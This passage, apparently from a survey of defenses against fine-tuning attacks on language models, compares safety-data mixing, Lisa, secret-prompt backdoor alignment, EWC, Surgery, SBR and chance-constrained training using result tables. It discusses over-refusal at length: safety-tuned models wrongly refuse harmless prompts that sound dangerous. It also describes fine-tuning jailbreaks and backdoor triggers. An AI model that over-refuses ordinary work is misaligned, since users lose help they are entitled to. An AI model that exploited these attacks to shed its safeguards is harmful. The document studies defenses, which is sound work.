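| T-Vaccine | Llama-2-7B | GSM8K | 0.1 | 3.6 | −51.7 |
| T-Vaccine | Gemma-2-2B | SST-2 | 0.1 | 4.2 | −42.7 |
| Booster | Llama-2-7B | SST-2 | 0 | −11.4 | +0.6 |
| Booster | Llama-2-7B | SST-2 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −25.4 |
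| Booster | Llama-2-7B | GSM8K | 0.1 | −1.9 | −8.4 |
| Booster | Llama-2-7B | AlpacaEval | 0.1 | 0.5 | −4.0 |
| Booster | Gemma-2-9B | SST-2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | −53.1 |
| Antibody | Llama-2-7B | GSM8K | 0 | −3.6 | −1.1 |
| Antibody | Llama-2-7B | GSM8K | 0.2 | −4.2 | −22.7 |
| Antibody | Llama-2-7B | AlpacaEval | 0.2 | 3.3 | −15.3 |
| Antibody | Qwen-2-7B | GSM8K | 0.2 | −2.6 | −13.9 |

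## Authors' own tests of mixing safety examples into the training data

A provider can also wait until a customer uploads a file and then add examples of its own, in which the model refuses a harmful request or answers it safely. Fine-tuning then minimizes

Σ_task −log P(y | x) + Σ_safety −log P(y | x)

where the first sum runs over the customer's examples, as in ordinary fine-tuning, and the second over the provider's.

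Safety examples change the model little while it still refuses reliably. For each word of a refusal, a training step raises the word's score in proportion to 1 − P, where P is the probability the model already gives that word. If the customer's data lowers P from 0.99 to 0.5, 1 − P rises from 0.01 to 0.5, so the increase in score is fifty times larger. A few safety examples should therefore interfere little with a harmless task and have the most effect when refusals begin to fail.

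Every safety example takes up training time, and a model trained on too many may learn to refuse anything that sounds alarming. The size of these effects depends on the number of safety examples, their share of the data, their wording, and whether the provider mixes them with the task data or alternates between the two.

### Safety examples in general instruction data

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added between 100 and 2,000 harmful requests with safe answers to a fixed set of 20,000 Alpaca instructions. Later papers call this method SafeInstr. The requests came from a dataset that Anthropic had gathered by paying people to provoke a model into harmful replies. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the answers, most of them refusals. The researchers then trained an adapter for LLaMA-7B, a base model with no safety training, on each mixture for up to four passes.

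After training on Alpaca alone, the model gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples was enough to reduce harmfulness substantially, both on a scoring model that Bianchi and colleagues trained and on OpenAI's moderation tool. General capability hardly moved:

| Safety examples added | Share of data | BoolQ | OpenBookQA | PIQA | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
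| 0 | 0% | 77.16 | 34.8 | 79.65 | 30.17 |
| 100 | 0.5% | 76.88 | 34.2 | 79.65 | 31.17 |
| 300 | 1.5% | 77.22 | 34.6 | 79.71 | 31.83 |
| 500 | 2.4% | 77.13 | 34.8 | 79.54 | 34.17 |
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 77.16 | 35.2 | 79.33 | 30.83 |
| 1,500 | 7.0% | 77.25 | 34.6 | 79.76 | 33.50 |
| 2,000 | 9.1% | 77.09 | 34.6 | 79.33 | 33.00 |

BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage, OpenBookQA of elementary science questions, and PIQA of choices between two ways of doing an everyday physical task. None of the scores in the table shows a trend as safety examples are added. Between 0 and 2,000 added examples, the BoolQ score fell by 0.07 points, or two questions out of 3,270, and the PIQA score fell by 0.32, or six out of 1,838. The AlpacaEval score rose by 2.8 points, but the margin of error on 300 instructions is about 7 points.

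Bianchi and colleagues tested for over-refusal by giving the models 50 harmless prompts from XSTest, a set of questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill weeds or where to shoot a photo. The more safety examples a model had seen, the more of these prompts it wrongly refused, and a model trained on 2,000 refused more than half. With 50 prompts, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, so the exact rate is uncertain, but over-refusal is clearly a large problem.

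The benchmarks' design makes them almost unable to detect refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous, even though a garden supplier would notice at once if its support model wouldn't discuss killing weeds. BoolQ, OpenBookQA and PIQA are multiple-choice tests, and the software that Bianchi and colleagues used scores them by comparing the probabilities of the listed answers, which don't include a refusal. AlpacaEval allows refusals, but few of its prompts sound dangerous. If one prompt in a hundred did and the model refused half of those, the average would fall by about half a point, far too little to notice with 300 prompts.

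The wording of the safety examples also matters. Bianchi and colleagues had rewritten the original attacks, which were questions ("How do I break into a house?"), as instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house"). Models trained on the original questions complied with malicious instructions more often than models trained on the rewritten versions. A half-and-half mixture worked about as well as instructions alone, so a provider that can't predict how people will phrase their requests should probably use both.

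This experiment measures general instruction-following rather than accuracy on a narrow customer task, so the accuracy loss U − D can't be calculated from it. The training file also contained no harmful examples, and LLaMA-7B had no refusals to lose. Bianchi and colleagues showed that a model can learn to refuse from a few hundred examples without losing general capability. Preserving existing refusals while a customer's data weakens them is a different problem, though probably an easier one when that data is harmless.

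### Safety data in released models

*Llama 2* (2023) describes the same kind of test with far more data. Meta trained six versions of a model on the same 900,000 or so helpfulness examples, adding anywhere from none to all of about 100,000 safety examples. As safety examples were added, the average safety score rose markedly, while the average helpfulness score stayed constant. Both scores came from models that Meta had trained to predict human preferences. Meta attributed the constant helpfulness score to the model already having enough helpfulness data.

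False refusals rose here as well. With all the safety data, the model wrongly refused about 0.05% of ordinary prompts, too few to show up in an average. The rate was much higher on 210 harmless prompts that Meta chose because they sound dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe.

*Tulu 3* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, tested the effect of safety data by removing it from a finished mixture, where it made up 110,983 of 939,344 prompts (12%). Without it, an 8B model's safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7, and its average over 12 benchmarks fell from 60.1 to 58.0. Most of the drop in the average came from the safety score, which is one of the 12. Over the other 11 benchmarks, the model averaged 57.1 with the safety data and 56.5 without it. Six of those scores were higher with the safety data, four were lower and one was the same.

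Four scores are lower with safety data, including the two for mathematics, GSM8K (by 0.7 points) and MATH (by 1.1). These differences come from single training runs and are too small to rely on. The developers conclude that safety data is "generally orthogonal" to the rest, which is consistent with the figures.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that 8B models needed a larger proportion of safety data than 70B models to become comparably safe, and that it was harder to keep both violations and false refusals low in the 8B models. Most tests of fine-tuning defenses use 7B or 8B models, so they may show more false refusals than a provider would see with a larger model.

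### What drives over-refusal

The number of safety examples is only part of the explanation. The developers of a 1B Brazilian-Portuguese model describe in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) how they expanded their harmful prompts from 50 to 465 and left the amount of general data alone. The share of general data fell from about 49% to 10.6%, and over-refusal nearly doubled. Restoring the share fixed most of the problem, although the model still refused some requests for advice on helping a friend in crisis until the developers added more examples of that kind. (They tracked these changes on only 34 prompts.)

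General harmless data does little to prevent over-refusal if it looks nothing like the harmful prompts. If the word "kill" appears only in requests the model must refuse, the model can get every training example right by refusing whenever the word appears. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) reports strong over-refusal with Alpaca as the harmless data. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* used the same design, and Bianchi and colleagues had suspected a similar problem in their own models. In the 2026 tests, harmless examples built from the phrases that trigger refusals gave a much better balance. The Tülu 3 developers also found that contrasting prompts of this kind helped prevent over-refusal.

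*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the effect of adding harmless prompts to the safety data. An 8B model trained only on difficult harmful prompts refused 74–84% of harmless prompts written in the style of an attack. When the researchers repeated the training with one harmless attack-style prompt for every harmful one, these refusals fell to 30–51%, but the success rate of real attacks rose from 2–3% to 5–8%. Most providers would accept that trade-off, though the remaining over-refusal is considerable. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) arrived at the same one-to-one ratio through a grid search, with 1,200 safety examples and 1,200 examples against over-refusal.

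The safety answers themselves can also cause false refusals. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares answers that only refuse, only explain what is wrong with the request, or do both. Models trained on explanations alone had the fewest false refusals at every size from 256 to 2,048 examples. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) replaced a growing fraction of Llama-2-7B's safety answers with ones that begin with a reflection on whether the request is safe. False refusals fell as the fraction grew, with no loss of safety or general performance. A provider could make either change without adding examples.

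### From a million examples to a customer's thousand

These results apply only partly to a customer's small fine-tuning file. Over-refusal is probably a greater risk there, because Llama 2's safety data was mixed with 900,000 varied examples of the model answering harmless requests, and a file of 1,000 film reviews has no such variety. Safety examples also make up more of a small file: 500 of them are 2.4% of the data when added to 20,000 instructions, but 33% when added to 1,000 reviews. However, the customer's model has usually had safety training already, so it may need far fewer safety examples than a model without it.

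The finding that capability does not suffer is harder to apply to fine-tuning on a customer's data, because it was measured on broad benchmarks rather than on the customer's task. A customer's file might also contain harmful examples meant to counteract the safety data, which a developer's own training mixture does not.

*DataRx* (2026) comes closer to the customer's situation. It mixed different shares of safety data into GSM8K training for three models of 7B and 8B parameters. Safer models generally refused more harmless prompts. A small number of examples from the Aegis collection cut the attack success rate substantially, though adding more sometimes raised it again. Adding safe examples from BeaverTails instead made the models less safe, which the researchers attribute to noisy data. BeaverTails is the usual source in this field, so some published results may understate what better safety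 examples could do.

### Lisa: alternating between safety and the task

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) use plain mixing on a customer's task as a baseline in *Lisa*. Their own method began with alternation, in which the provider trains on safety examples for 100 steps, then on the customer's data for 900, and repeats. They found that with so few safety steps, the weights swing back and forth, and each block of task steps undoes much of the safety training before it.

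Lisa adds a penalty on how far the weights move within each block:

safety steps: minimize L_safe(w) + (ρ/2) × ‖w − w_task‖²

task steps: minimize L_task(w) + (ρ/2) × ‖w − w_safe‖²

L_safe and L_task are the losses on the safety data and the task data. w_safe and w_task are the model's weights at the end of the last block of safety steps and task steps, respectively. ρ sets the strength of the penalty and is unrelated to Vaccine's ρ.

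A toy model with a single weight w shows the effect of the penalty. Let L_safe = w²/2, which is lowest at w = 0, and L_task = (w − 1)²/2, which is lowest at w = 1. The best compromise is w = 0.5. Without the penalty, long blocks move w all the way to 0 and then to 1, so the last task block erases the safety training. With ρ = 1, w ends up alternating between 1/3 and 2/3, and with ρ = 9, between 0.47 and 0.53. But a strong penalty also slows learning. Starting from w = 0 with ρ = 9, the first task block moves w only to 0.1, so if a customer's file is too small for many blocks, w may never reach the compromise.

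Huang and colleagues aligned a raw Llama-2-7B on 10,000 safety examples and then fine-tuned it on data that was 10% harmful. They reused those examples for alternation and Lisa, and mixed in 1,000 of them for the plain baseline. Each cell gives task accuracy, then the harmful score:

| Method | SST-2, 1,000 examples | SST-2, 5,000 examples | GSM8K, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 95.1% / 44.7 | 95.0% / 51.6 | 22.1% / 52.3 |
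| Plain mixing | 94.7% / 39.7 | 95.2% / 43.9 | 21.5% / 48.9 |
| Alternation | 95.1% / 43.2 | 95.2% / 49.0 | 23.0% / 48.0 |
| Lisa | 91.3% / 34.8 | 94.8% / 40.2 | 17.9% / 36.8 |

Mixing and alternation barely lowered accuracy in these tests, but they also gave rather little protection. Lisa protected much better. The aligned model's harmful score was 33.9 before any fine-tuning, so Lisa prevented most of the increase on GSM8K. It also lowered accuracy by 4.2 points, more than the 3.5-point margin of error for 1,000 test questions. A model trained only on safety examples scored about 4% on GSM8K. Measured from that baseline, with Lisa the customer keeps roughly three-quarters of the accuracy gained from fine-tuning, and with plain mixing nearly all of it.

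*Lisa* claims in its abstract to maintain accuracy on user tasks, and its introduction puts the loss at up to 0.43%. That figure is relative to alternation, not to an undefended model, and is an average over five harmful ratios on SST-2 with 5,000 examples. SST-2 is a sentiment task, and sentiment with plenty of data is the easiest case in the table. With 1,000 examples, Lisa loses 3.8 points on the same task, and the loss shrinks steadily as the number of examples grows. The slow start in the toy model would explain this. At 20 passes in batches of five, 1,000 examples allow about four rounds of alternation, and 5,000 allow about twenty.

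The loss of accuracy seems to come from the penalty rather than the safety steps. Averaged over the five harmful ratios on SST-2, alternation without the penalty scored 95.2%, the penalty without safety steps 87.0%, and the two together 94.8%. The more accurate setups also had higher harmful scores, at 46.1, 32.5 and 39.6 respectively. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 14.3% with 100 safety steps in every 1,000 to 18.7% with 900. Huang and colleagues think that with few safety steps the penalty holds the model near its starting point, where it is safe but can't do the task.

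The 14.3% is puzzling because it appears to come from the same default setting that gave 17.9% in the table. If both figures are right, the loss in GSM8K accuracy could range from 4 to 8 points depending on the run.

On Mistral-7B, Lisa did better than the undefended model on GSM8K (28.0% against 24.3%) and SST-2, and worse on AG News and AlpacaEval. Mistral-7B reached 34.6% on GSM8K without any safety training, so Lisa regained fewer than four of the ten points the undefended model had lost.

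In one comparison, a simpler defense did at least as well as Lisa. Huang and colleagues ran the customer's file through a moderation model, deleted whatever it flagged and fine-tuned as usual. With a harmful ratio of 10%, filtering gave 95.3% accuracy on SST-2 and a harmful score of 35.0, while Lisa on the unfiltered file gave 94.8% and 37.3. The filter had an advantage because it was built on BeaverTails, the source of the harmful examples, and the same model judged the final answers. It would also miss the "obedient agent" conversations that got past every moderation tool in the GPT-3.5 experiments. Since a provider would presumably filter anyway, the more useful comparison is between filtering alone and filtering followed by Lisa. Adding Lisa lowered the harmful score by another 0.8 points and accuracy by about half a point.

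### Backdoor Enhanced Alignment: refusals tied to a secret prompt

In a backdoor attack, someone plants training examples that share an odd trigger phrase, and the model later misbehaves whenever the phrase appears. A handful of examples can be enough. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment*, turned this into a defense. The provider writes a secret prompt s of 150 random tokens (words or fragments of words) and puts it in front of its own safety examples only. Fine-tuning minimizes

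Σ_customer −log P(a | c, u) + Σ_safety −log P(a | s + c, u)

where c is the system prompt (standing instructions to the model), u the request and a the answer. When the finished model goes into service, the provider silently adds s to every conversation. Any harmful examples in the customer's file lack the secret prompt, so the model can fit them and still refuse whenever the prompt is there.

In the hardest test, the customer's file held 100 harmful examples and nothing else. Fine-tuning on it raised the attack success rate of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 3% to 95%. Mixing in 11 ordinary safety examples cut the rate to 35%, and adding the secret prompt to those 11 examples cut it to 4%. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rates were 76% without a defense, 60% with ordinary safety examples and 15% with the secret prompt. If the provider left the prompt out when using the defended Llama model, the rate rose to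 26%, so most of the improvement over ordinary safety examples depends on using the prompt.

The 11 safety examples included one for each of the 11 categories of harm in the test. They came from the same benchmark as the test prompts, though Wang and colleagues kept the two sets apart. When a language model wrote the safety examples instead, the attack success rate was 21%. A provider that can't anticipate the kinds of harm its customers' users will ask about should expect a rate closer to this.

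Wang and colleagues also tested two customer tasks, summarizing dialogues and translating questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Each file had 1,000 task examples, with or without 100 harmful ones. The task score is ROUGE-1, here from 0 to 1:

| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Summaries | Attack success | SQL | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.26 | 3% | 0.16 | 3% |
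| Harmful data, no defense | 0.48 | 72% | 0.95 | 56% |
| Harmful data, plain mixing | 0.47 | 23% | 0.92 | 15% |
| Harmful data, secret prompt | 0.46 | 11% | 0.91 | 7% |
| Clean data, no defense | 0.48 | 7% | 0.95 | 9% |
| Clean data, secret prompt | 0.45 | 0.7% | 0.92 | 0.7% |

With harmful data, the customer keeps about 91% of the improvement on summaries and 95% on SQL. With clean data, the figures are 86% and 96%, but the provider used 55 safety examples in that test. Each score is based on 200 test examples, and rounding to two decimals alone could shift the summary percentages by several points. Plain mixing causes most of the loss on SQL, and adding the secret prompt lowers the score by only another 0.01 on either task. Some loss from the prompt would not be surprising, since the model learns the task without the prompt's 150 random tokens and then has to do it with them.

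ROUGE-1 probably overstates the accuracy of the SQL results. A query that selects the wrong column still shares most of its words with the correct one, so it scores high despite returning the wrong data. A drop from 0.95 to 0.91 could mean that many queries each have one small error, and the share that still run correctly could have fallen by much more than four points. Running the queries would show how much that share changed.

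The last row of the table also suggests a risk of over-refusal. After fine-tuning on clean data, the defended model failed to refuse 2 of the 275 harmful test prompts, compared with 9 for Meta's original chat model. The defense therefore made the model more likely to refuse than it was before fine-tuning, and every training example with the secret prompt had paired a harmful request with a safe answer. Wang and colleagues checked general capability with science questions, MMLU and MT-Bench, which contain few harmless prompts that sound dangerous. A test like XSTest, run with the secret prompt in place, would show whether the model also refuses more harmless requests from the customer's users.

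## Authors' own tests of limits on what fine-tuning may change

Lisa lost accuracy mainly through its penalty on how far the weights could move, not through its safety examples. Several other defenses consist of little more than such a penalty. The provider minimizes

L_task(w) + λ × D(w)

where L_task is the ordinary loss on the customer's data, D(w) measures how far the model has drifted from the aligned one, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. With λ = 0 this is ordinary fine-tuning. If D counts every change to the model, a very large λ leaves the aligned model as it was, and the customer gets nothing.

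Penalizing only some weight changes could reduce task performance much less than penalizing all of them. Suppose a model has two weights that both start at 0, only w₂ affects refusals, and the task loss is ((w₁ − 1)² + (w₂ − 0.2)²)/2. A heavy penalty on both weights keeps both near 0, and the task loss stays near its starting value of 0.52. An equally heavy penalty on w₂ alone protects refusals just as well but lets w₁ reach 1, and the loss falls to 0.02. In a model with billions of weights, it is hard to find the ones that affect refusals.

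### Penalties on all the weights or outputs

Elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, comes from research on models that forget old tasks when they learn new ones. Its penalty is

D(w) = ½ Σ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

where wᵢ* is a weight's value after the earlier training and Fᵢ estimates how much that training depends on it. Each weight is in effect on a spring, and the important weights have stiffer springs. A KL penalty limits changes in the model's outputs instead. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of word probabilities is from another.

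Huang and colleagues ran both as comparisons for Vaccine. EWC was very expensive on Llama-2-7B:

| Task | Accuracy without defense | Accuracy with EWC | Share of gain retained | Change in harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 94.8% | 87.4% | 90% | −2.2 |
| AG News | 89.2% | 66.8% | 63% | −2.8 |
| GSM8K | 23.4% | 5.8% | 17% | −17.0 |
| AlpacaEval | 43.1% | 27.9% | not known | −12.2 |

The shares use the same rough starting scores as before. On AG News, the customer loses 22 points of accuracy, while the drop in harmful score is within the margin of error. On GSM8K, the defense does protect the model, but the model learns almost no arithmetic.

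The harmful score with EWC on SST-2 was exactly 50.6 for nine training files, which ranged from clean to 20% harmful and from 500 to 2,500 examples. EWC apparently kept the model's answers to harmful prompts from changing while still letting it learn to classify reviews. The loss of accuracy grew from 6.0 points with 500 examples to 8.0 with 2,500. With a smaller model, OPT-2.7B, accuracy fell from 92.0% to 47.2%, which is about what guessing would give.

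The KL penalty did worse, with SST-2 accuracy between 84.6% and 85.8% at all five harmful ratios. Those five entries average 85.32%, which is 9.1 points below the undefended model, although Huang and colleagues print the average as 59.08%. The penalty also did not lower the average harmful score, which was 54.8 with it and 53.2 without it.

A gentler penalty might have been a better bargain. Huang and colleagues varied the weight λ when they added EWC to the fine-tuning of a Vaccine-aligned model. Each cell gives task accuracy, then the harmful score:

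| EWC weight λ | SST-2 | AG News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 17.6% / 43.8 | 28.8% / 43.8 | 2.2% / 43.8 |
| 0 (Vaccine alone) | 93.8% / 48.2 | 89.2% / 47.8 | 20.2% / 69.4 |
| 10⁶ | 93.6% / 48.8 | 89.0% / 48.0 | 21.2% / 69.8 |
| 10⁹ | 92.2% / 44.6 | 88.0% / 44.8 | 19.4% / 70.0 |
| 10¹² | 54.4% / 43.0 | 58.6% / 43.2 | 6.2% / 42.8 |

On the two classification tasks, λ = 10⁹ looks like a fair compromise. It reverses most of the rise in harmful score and lowers accuracy by a point or two, although the rise was only about four points. On GSM8K, where fine-tuning damaged safety far more, the same setting gives no protection. The strongest penalty restores safety completely but keeps only 4 of the 18 points of accuracy gained from fine-tuning. There may be a usable setting between 10⁹ and 10¹², but the sweep tested no values in that range.

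### Why distance is a poor measure

These defenses may reduce accuracy partly because harmful behavior requires only a small change to the model. *Safety Anchor* fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 500 harmful examples while penalizing the distance between the new weights and the aligned ones. Between steps 60 and 600, the harmful score rose from 8 to 73, but the distance stayed at about 0.9. Limiting the drift in hidden embeddings failed in the same way. Ordinary fine-tuning on 500 film reviews moved the weights by more than 2, so a limit on distance could restrict a customer before it restricts an attacker. However, the film-review run had no penalty, and the model might have learned that task within a shorter distance too.

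Blocking particular directions of change doesn't look promising either. The same researchers confined each of eight attacks to one randomly chosen input direction per weight matrix. All eight raised the harmful score above 65, and their weight changes had almost nothing in common. *AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore instead penalizes every change except those along the direction from the unaligned weights to the aligned ones. On AG News, Llama-2-7B-Chat averaged 83.8% accuracy with this defense and 83.3% without it, and the defense lowered the harmful score from 21.5 to 4.1.

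### Surgery: limiting attention on harmful prompts

Surgery penalizes a change in how the model reads harmful text. In a language model, components called attention heads determine how much each token draws on other tokens. Many heads direct a large share of their attention to a single token, usually the first one, which researchers call an attention sink. The provider measures this share for each head h on harmful prompts with harmful answers, then on harmful prompts with refusals, and takes the difference d_h. The penalty is

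D = average over heads of max(0, d_h)

Suppose one head puts 62% of its attention on the sink for harmful answers and 60% for refusals, while another puts 50% on it for harmful answers and 55% for refusals. The first head adds 0.02, and the second adds nothing because its share is lower for harmful answers, so the average is 0.01. Multiplying by the default λ of 300 gives a penalty of 3.

This penalty has no term that ties weights to their old values or involves the customer's prompts. It also changes the aligned model, since about half the heads start with a positive d_h and training pushes more than 96% of them toward negative values. The evidence that heads with positive d_h cause harm is shaky. *Surgery* reports that switching them off increases harmfulness, then concludes a few lines later that it reduces harmfulness.

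Surgery lowered accuracy by at most 1.7 points in these tests and sometimes raised it. With 10% harmful data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 94.5% on SST-2 with or without Surgery. With Surgery, its accuracy fell from 90.3% to 88.6% on AG News and rose from 64.7% to 68.5% on GSM8K, while harmful scores fell by 19 to 25 points. On clean GSM8K data, accuracy rose from 67.2% to 69.4%. GSM8K results were close to the baseline for Gemma-2-9B (77.1% against 77.0%) and Qwen2.5-14B (89.7% against 90.7%).

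The improvement on Llama probably reflects the baseline more than Surgery, because several unrelated defenses beat the same baseline by about as much. Accuracy also depends heavily on the learning rate. At a tenth of the default rate, undefended fine-tuning reached 47.7% on GSM8K, while Surgery reached only 19.4%, with a harmful score of 1.5. Perhaps the penalty reshapes the attention heads early and the model then needs larger updates to learn the task. At ten times the default rate, both models scored below 10%. A provider that lets customers choose the learning rate could see anything from a small gain to a loss of 28 points.

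Raising λ did little harm on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Between λ = 0.1 and λ = 500, the harmful score fell from 25.0 to 8.4 while GSM8K accuracy stayed between 67.4% and 68.5%. On Qwen2.5-14B, however, going from 300 to 500 lowered accuracy from 90.8% to 86.7% and doubled the harmful score to 22.2. (The run at 300 had scored 89.7% in the comparison of models, so about a point of this may be noise.)

### Safety Bottleneck Regularization: anchoring the last step

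However a model's internal workings change, it still chooses each word by multiplying its final hidden state (the last layer's embedding) by a fixed vector for every word in its vocabulary. Safety Bottleneck Regularization, or SBR, acts at this point. Before fine-tuning, the provider runs a few harmful prompts through the aligned model and stores the final hidden state for each. During fine-tuning it minimizes

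L_task + λ × average over the prompts of ‖h_new − h_stored‖²

with λ = 50 and eight prompts by default. Strictly speaking, this holds only the model's readiness to begin its answer the same way. The rest of the refusal has to follow from the opening, and prompts outside the eight have to behave like those inside.

Both seem to happen. Even a single prompt lowered the harmful score on SST-2 from 67.8 to about 6. To explain this, the researchers measured squared distances between hidden states. On average, 100 unseen harmful prompts lay about 2.5 from the anchor, and 100 film reviews about 6.8. But film reviews are easy to distinguish from harmful prompts. A question about killing weeds may well lie closer to the anchor, and the experiments don't test for over-refusal.

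With 10% harmful data, SBR changed the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B very little:

| Task | Accuracy without defense | Accuracy with SBR | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 94.6% | 94.2% | 67.8 → 5.8 |
| AG News | 91.0% | 90.1% | 69.7 → 5.1 |
| GSM8K | 82.8% | 82.6% | 71.1 → 5.6 |
| AlpacaEval | 43.9% | 45.8% | 74.2 → 6.2 |

SBR probably causes a small loss of accuracy on SST-2. Across three models and four proportions of harmful data, accuracy was lower with SBR in nine of twelve comparisons, by an average of about half a point. Raising λ from 50 to 200 increased the accuracy loss on Llama to 1.7 points. The experiments don't test clean customer data, the case that matters to most customers.

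The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because *Safety Anchor* doesn't report the model's accuracy before fine-tuning. If the model could already solve about 80% of the problems, a defense that blocked all learning would also appear not to reduce accuracy. Another defense in the same experiment reached 88.0%, so 82.8% is not the best this model can do. To show that SBR lets a model learn arithmetic, the researchers would need to start with a model that can't yet do it.

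### Chance-constrained fine-tuning

A limit on average drift can hide a few serious failures. Suppose the loss on ten of 100 safe answers rises by 1, so that the model becomes about a third as likely to give them, and the other 90 stay the same. The average rise is only 0.1. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, limit the number of failures instead. For each safe answer i, let Δᵢ be the rise in its loss since alignment. They require that

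fraction of safe answers with Δᵢ > τ ≤ α

with τ = 0.1 and α = 0.05. At most one safe answer in twenty may become more than about 10% less likely.

Gradient descent can't use a yes-or-no count, so they replace it with the average of max(1 + β(Δᵢ − τ), 0), where β = 10, and require this average to be at most α. With their settings, the expression simplifies to max(10Δᵢ, 0). Training therefore limits the average rise in loss to 0.005, counting improvements as zero, which is far stricter than the stated aim. For example, if the loss on every safe answer rose by 0.05, none would break the original limit, but the new average would be 0.5, ten times α.

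At each step, the provider computes the ordinary update and checks whether it would break the limit. If it would, the provider subtracts just enough of the safety gradient to prevent that, so λ is not fixed. For example, suppose the model is exactly at the limit and only movement in the second coordinate harms safety. An ordinary update of (1, 1) is then corrected to (1, 0). Gradient surgery works similarly. Computing the safety gradient roughly doubles the training time. The guarantee holds only for exact gradients, but the provider estimates the safety gradient from ten examples at a time.

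Entesari and Fazlyab tested an extreme case in which half of the 1,000 training examples were harmful. On SST-2, the defense lowered accuracy by 1.0 to 2.3 points. On AG News, its effect ranged from a 3.7-point gain for Qwen-3.5-4B to a 5.2-point loss for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. But the AG News scores are suspect, because an answer counted as correct if it contained the right topic anywhere. Qwen-3.5-4B scored 100% before any fine-tuning and 89% after. The original model may have done so well by naming several topics in each answer.

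The costs on GSM8K were much larger for two of the three models:

| Model | As released | After alignment | Undefended fine-tuning | Defended fine-tuning | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 28.0% | 17.0% | 63.3% | 26.7% | 63.7 → 36.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 38.0% | 25.0% | 30.0% | 32.5% | 68.1 → 54.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 18.5% | 17.5% | 35.5% | 26.8% | 89.4 → 79.4 |

Qwen-3.5-4B keeps about a fifth of its improvement over the aligned model, and Llama keeps about half. Both Qwen models end up below the score they had as released, so a customer who wanted a model for arithmetic would have done better not to fine-tune them. The exact figures are uncertain because each comes from three runs on 200 test questions. For Qwen-3.5-4B, the standard deviation between runs was 11 points, and in a separate comparison the same method scored 14.0%, below the aligned model's score.

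The loss was also large with only 5% harmful data, so the unusual share of harmful data doesn't explain it. At 5%, the defense lowered Qwen-3.5-4B's harmful score from 47.0 to 38.6, but it also lowered accuracy by 27 points, from 66.5% to 39.5%. Entesari and Fazlyab conclude that none of the defenses they tested combined high accuracy with low harm on GSM8K. However, they chose their settings on SST-2, where the settings hardly affected accuracy. A looser limit might have been much better for arithmetic.

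The method also preserves harmfulness already present in the starting model. Llama's harmful score was 55.3 as released and 78.6 after the extra alignment, and the defense then kept it near 79. When Entesari and Fazlyab started from a Llama model aligned with Antibody, the harmful score after GSM8K fine-tuning was 54.3 and accuracy was 30.0%, both better than with ordinary alignment.

### Whether narrower limits cost less

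The table gives accuracy costs relative to fine-tuning without the limit.

| Limit | Model | Harmful ratio | SST-2 | AG News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | Llama-2-7B | 0.05 or 0.1 | 7.4 | 22.4 | 17.6 |
| EWC at λ = 10¹², added to Vaccine | Llama-2-7B | 0.1 | 39.4 | 30.6 | 14.0 |
| Surgery | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.7 | −3.8 |
| SBR | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
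| Chance constraint | Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.5 | 1.6 | −3.7 | 36.6 |
| Chance constraint | Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.5 | 2.3 | 0.1 | −2.5 |
| Chance constraint | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.5 | 1.0 | 5.2 | 8.7 |

Surgery and SBR appear to reduce task accuracy far less than EWC does, and the sweeps of λ, which each keep the model and task the same, suggest that part of the difference is real. On GSM8K, EWC gave no protection until it had stopped most of the learning, while Surgery reduced the harmful score by about two-thirds with no loss of accuracy on Llama. This would make sense if Surgery's penalty can fall to zero while the model keeps changing in other ways.

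But a limit that ignores the weights, such as the chance constraint, can still lower accuracy substantially. The chance constraint preserves the probability of whole answers from 5,000 safety examples, with almost no slack, while SBR preserves one hidden state for each of eight prompts. How much behavior a limit preserves may therefore affect accuracy more than whether it acts on weights or outputs. Classification tasks are a poor test of this, since the chance constraint lowered SST-2 accuracy by at most 2.3 points for all three models.

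The models and test conditions differ too much to settle the matter. After undefended fine-tuning on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B scored 82.8% in the SBR experiments, while the Instruct version scored 35.5% in the chance-constraint experiments. The latter used a larger share of harmful data and capped answers at 256 tokens, which may explain some of that gap. Under EWC, Llama-2-7B also had to learn arithmetic almost from nothing, whereas the newer models may have needed to learn much less.

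*Safety Anchor* and *Surgery* both compare their narrower limits with Lisa, which limits movement in all the weights. This gives a partial check on whether broad limits reduce accuracy more than narrow ones. On GSM8K, Lisa lost 10.6 points in the *Safety Anchor* experiments, where SBR lost 0.2. In the *Surgery* experiments, Lisa scored 4.8 points above the undefended model and one point above Surgery. Lisa's effect on accuracy therefore differed by about 15 points between the two papers, more than the gap between Lisa and the narrower method in either one.

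## Authors' own tests of projecting or merging low-rank adapters

Limits such as Surgery and SBR require the provider to change the customer's training run. A provider can instead fine-tune on the customer's file as usual, then edit the finished adapter. This works with any training software, but the provider has to work out from the adapter's weights which parts weaken refusals.

### How Safe LoRA edits an adapter

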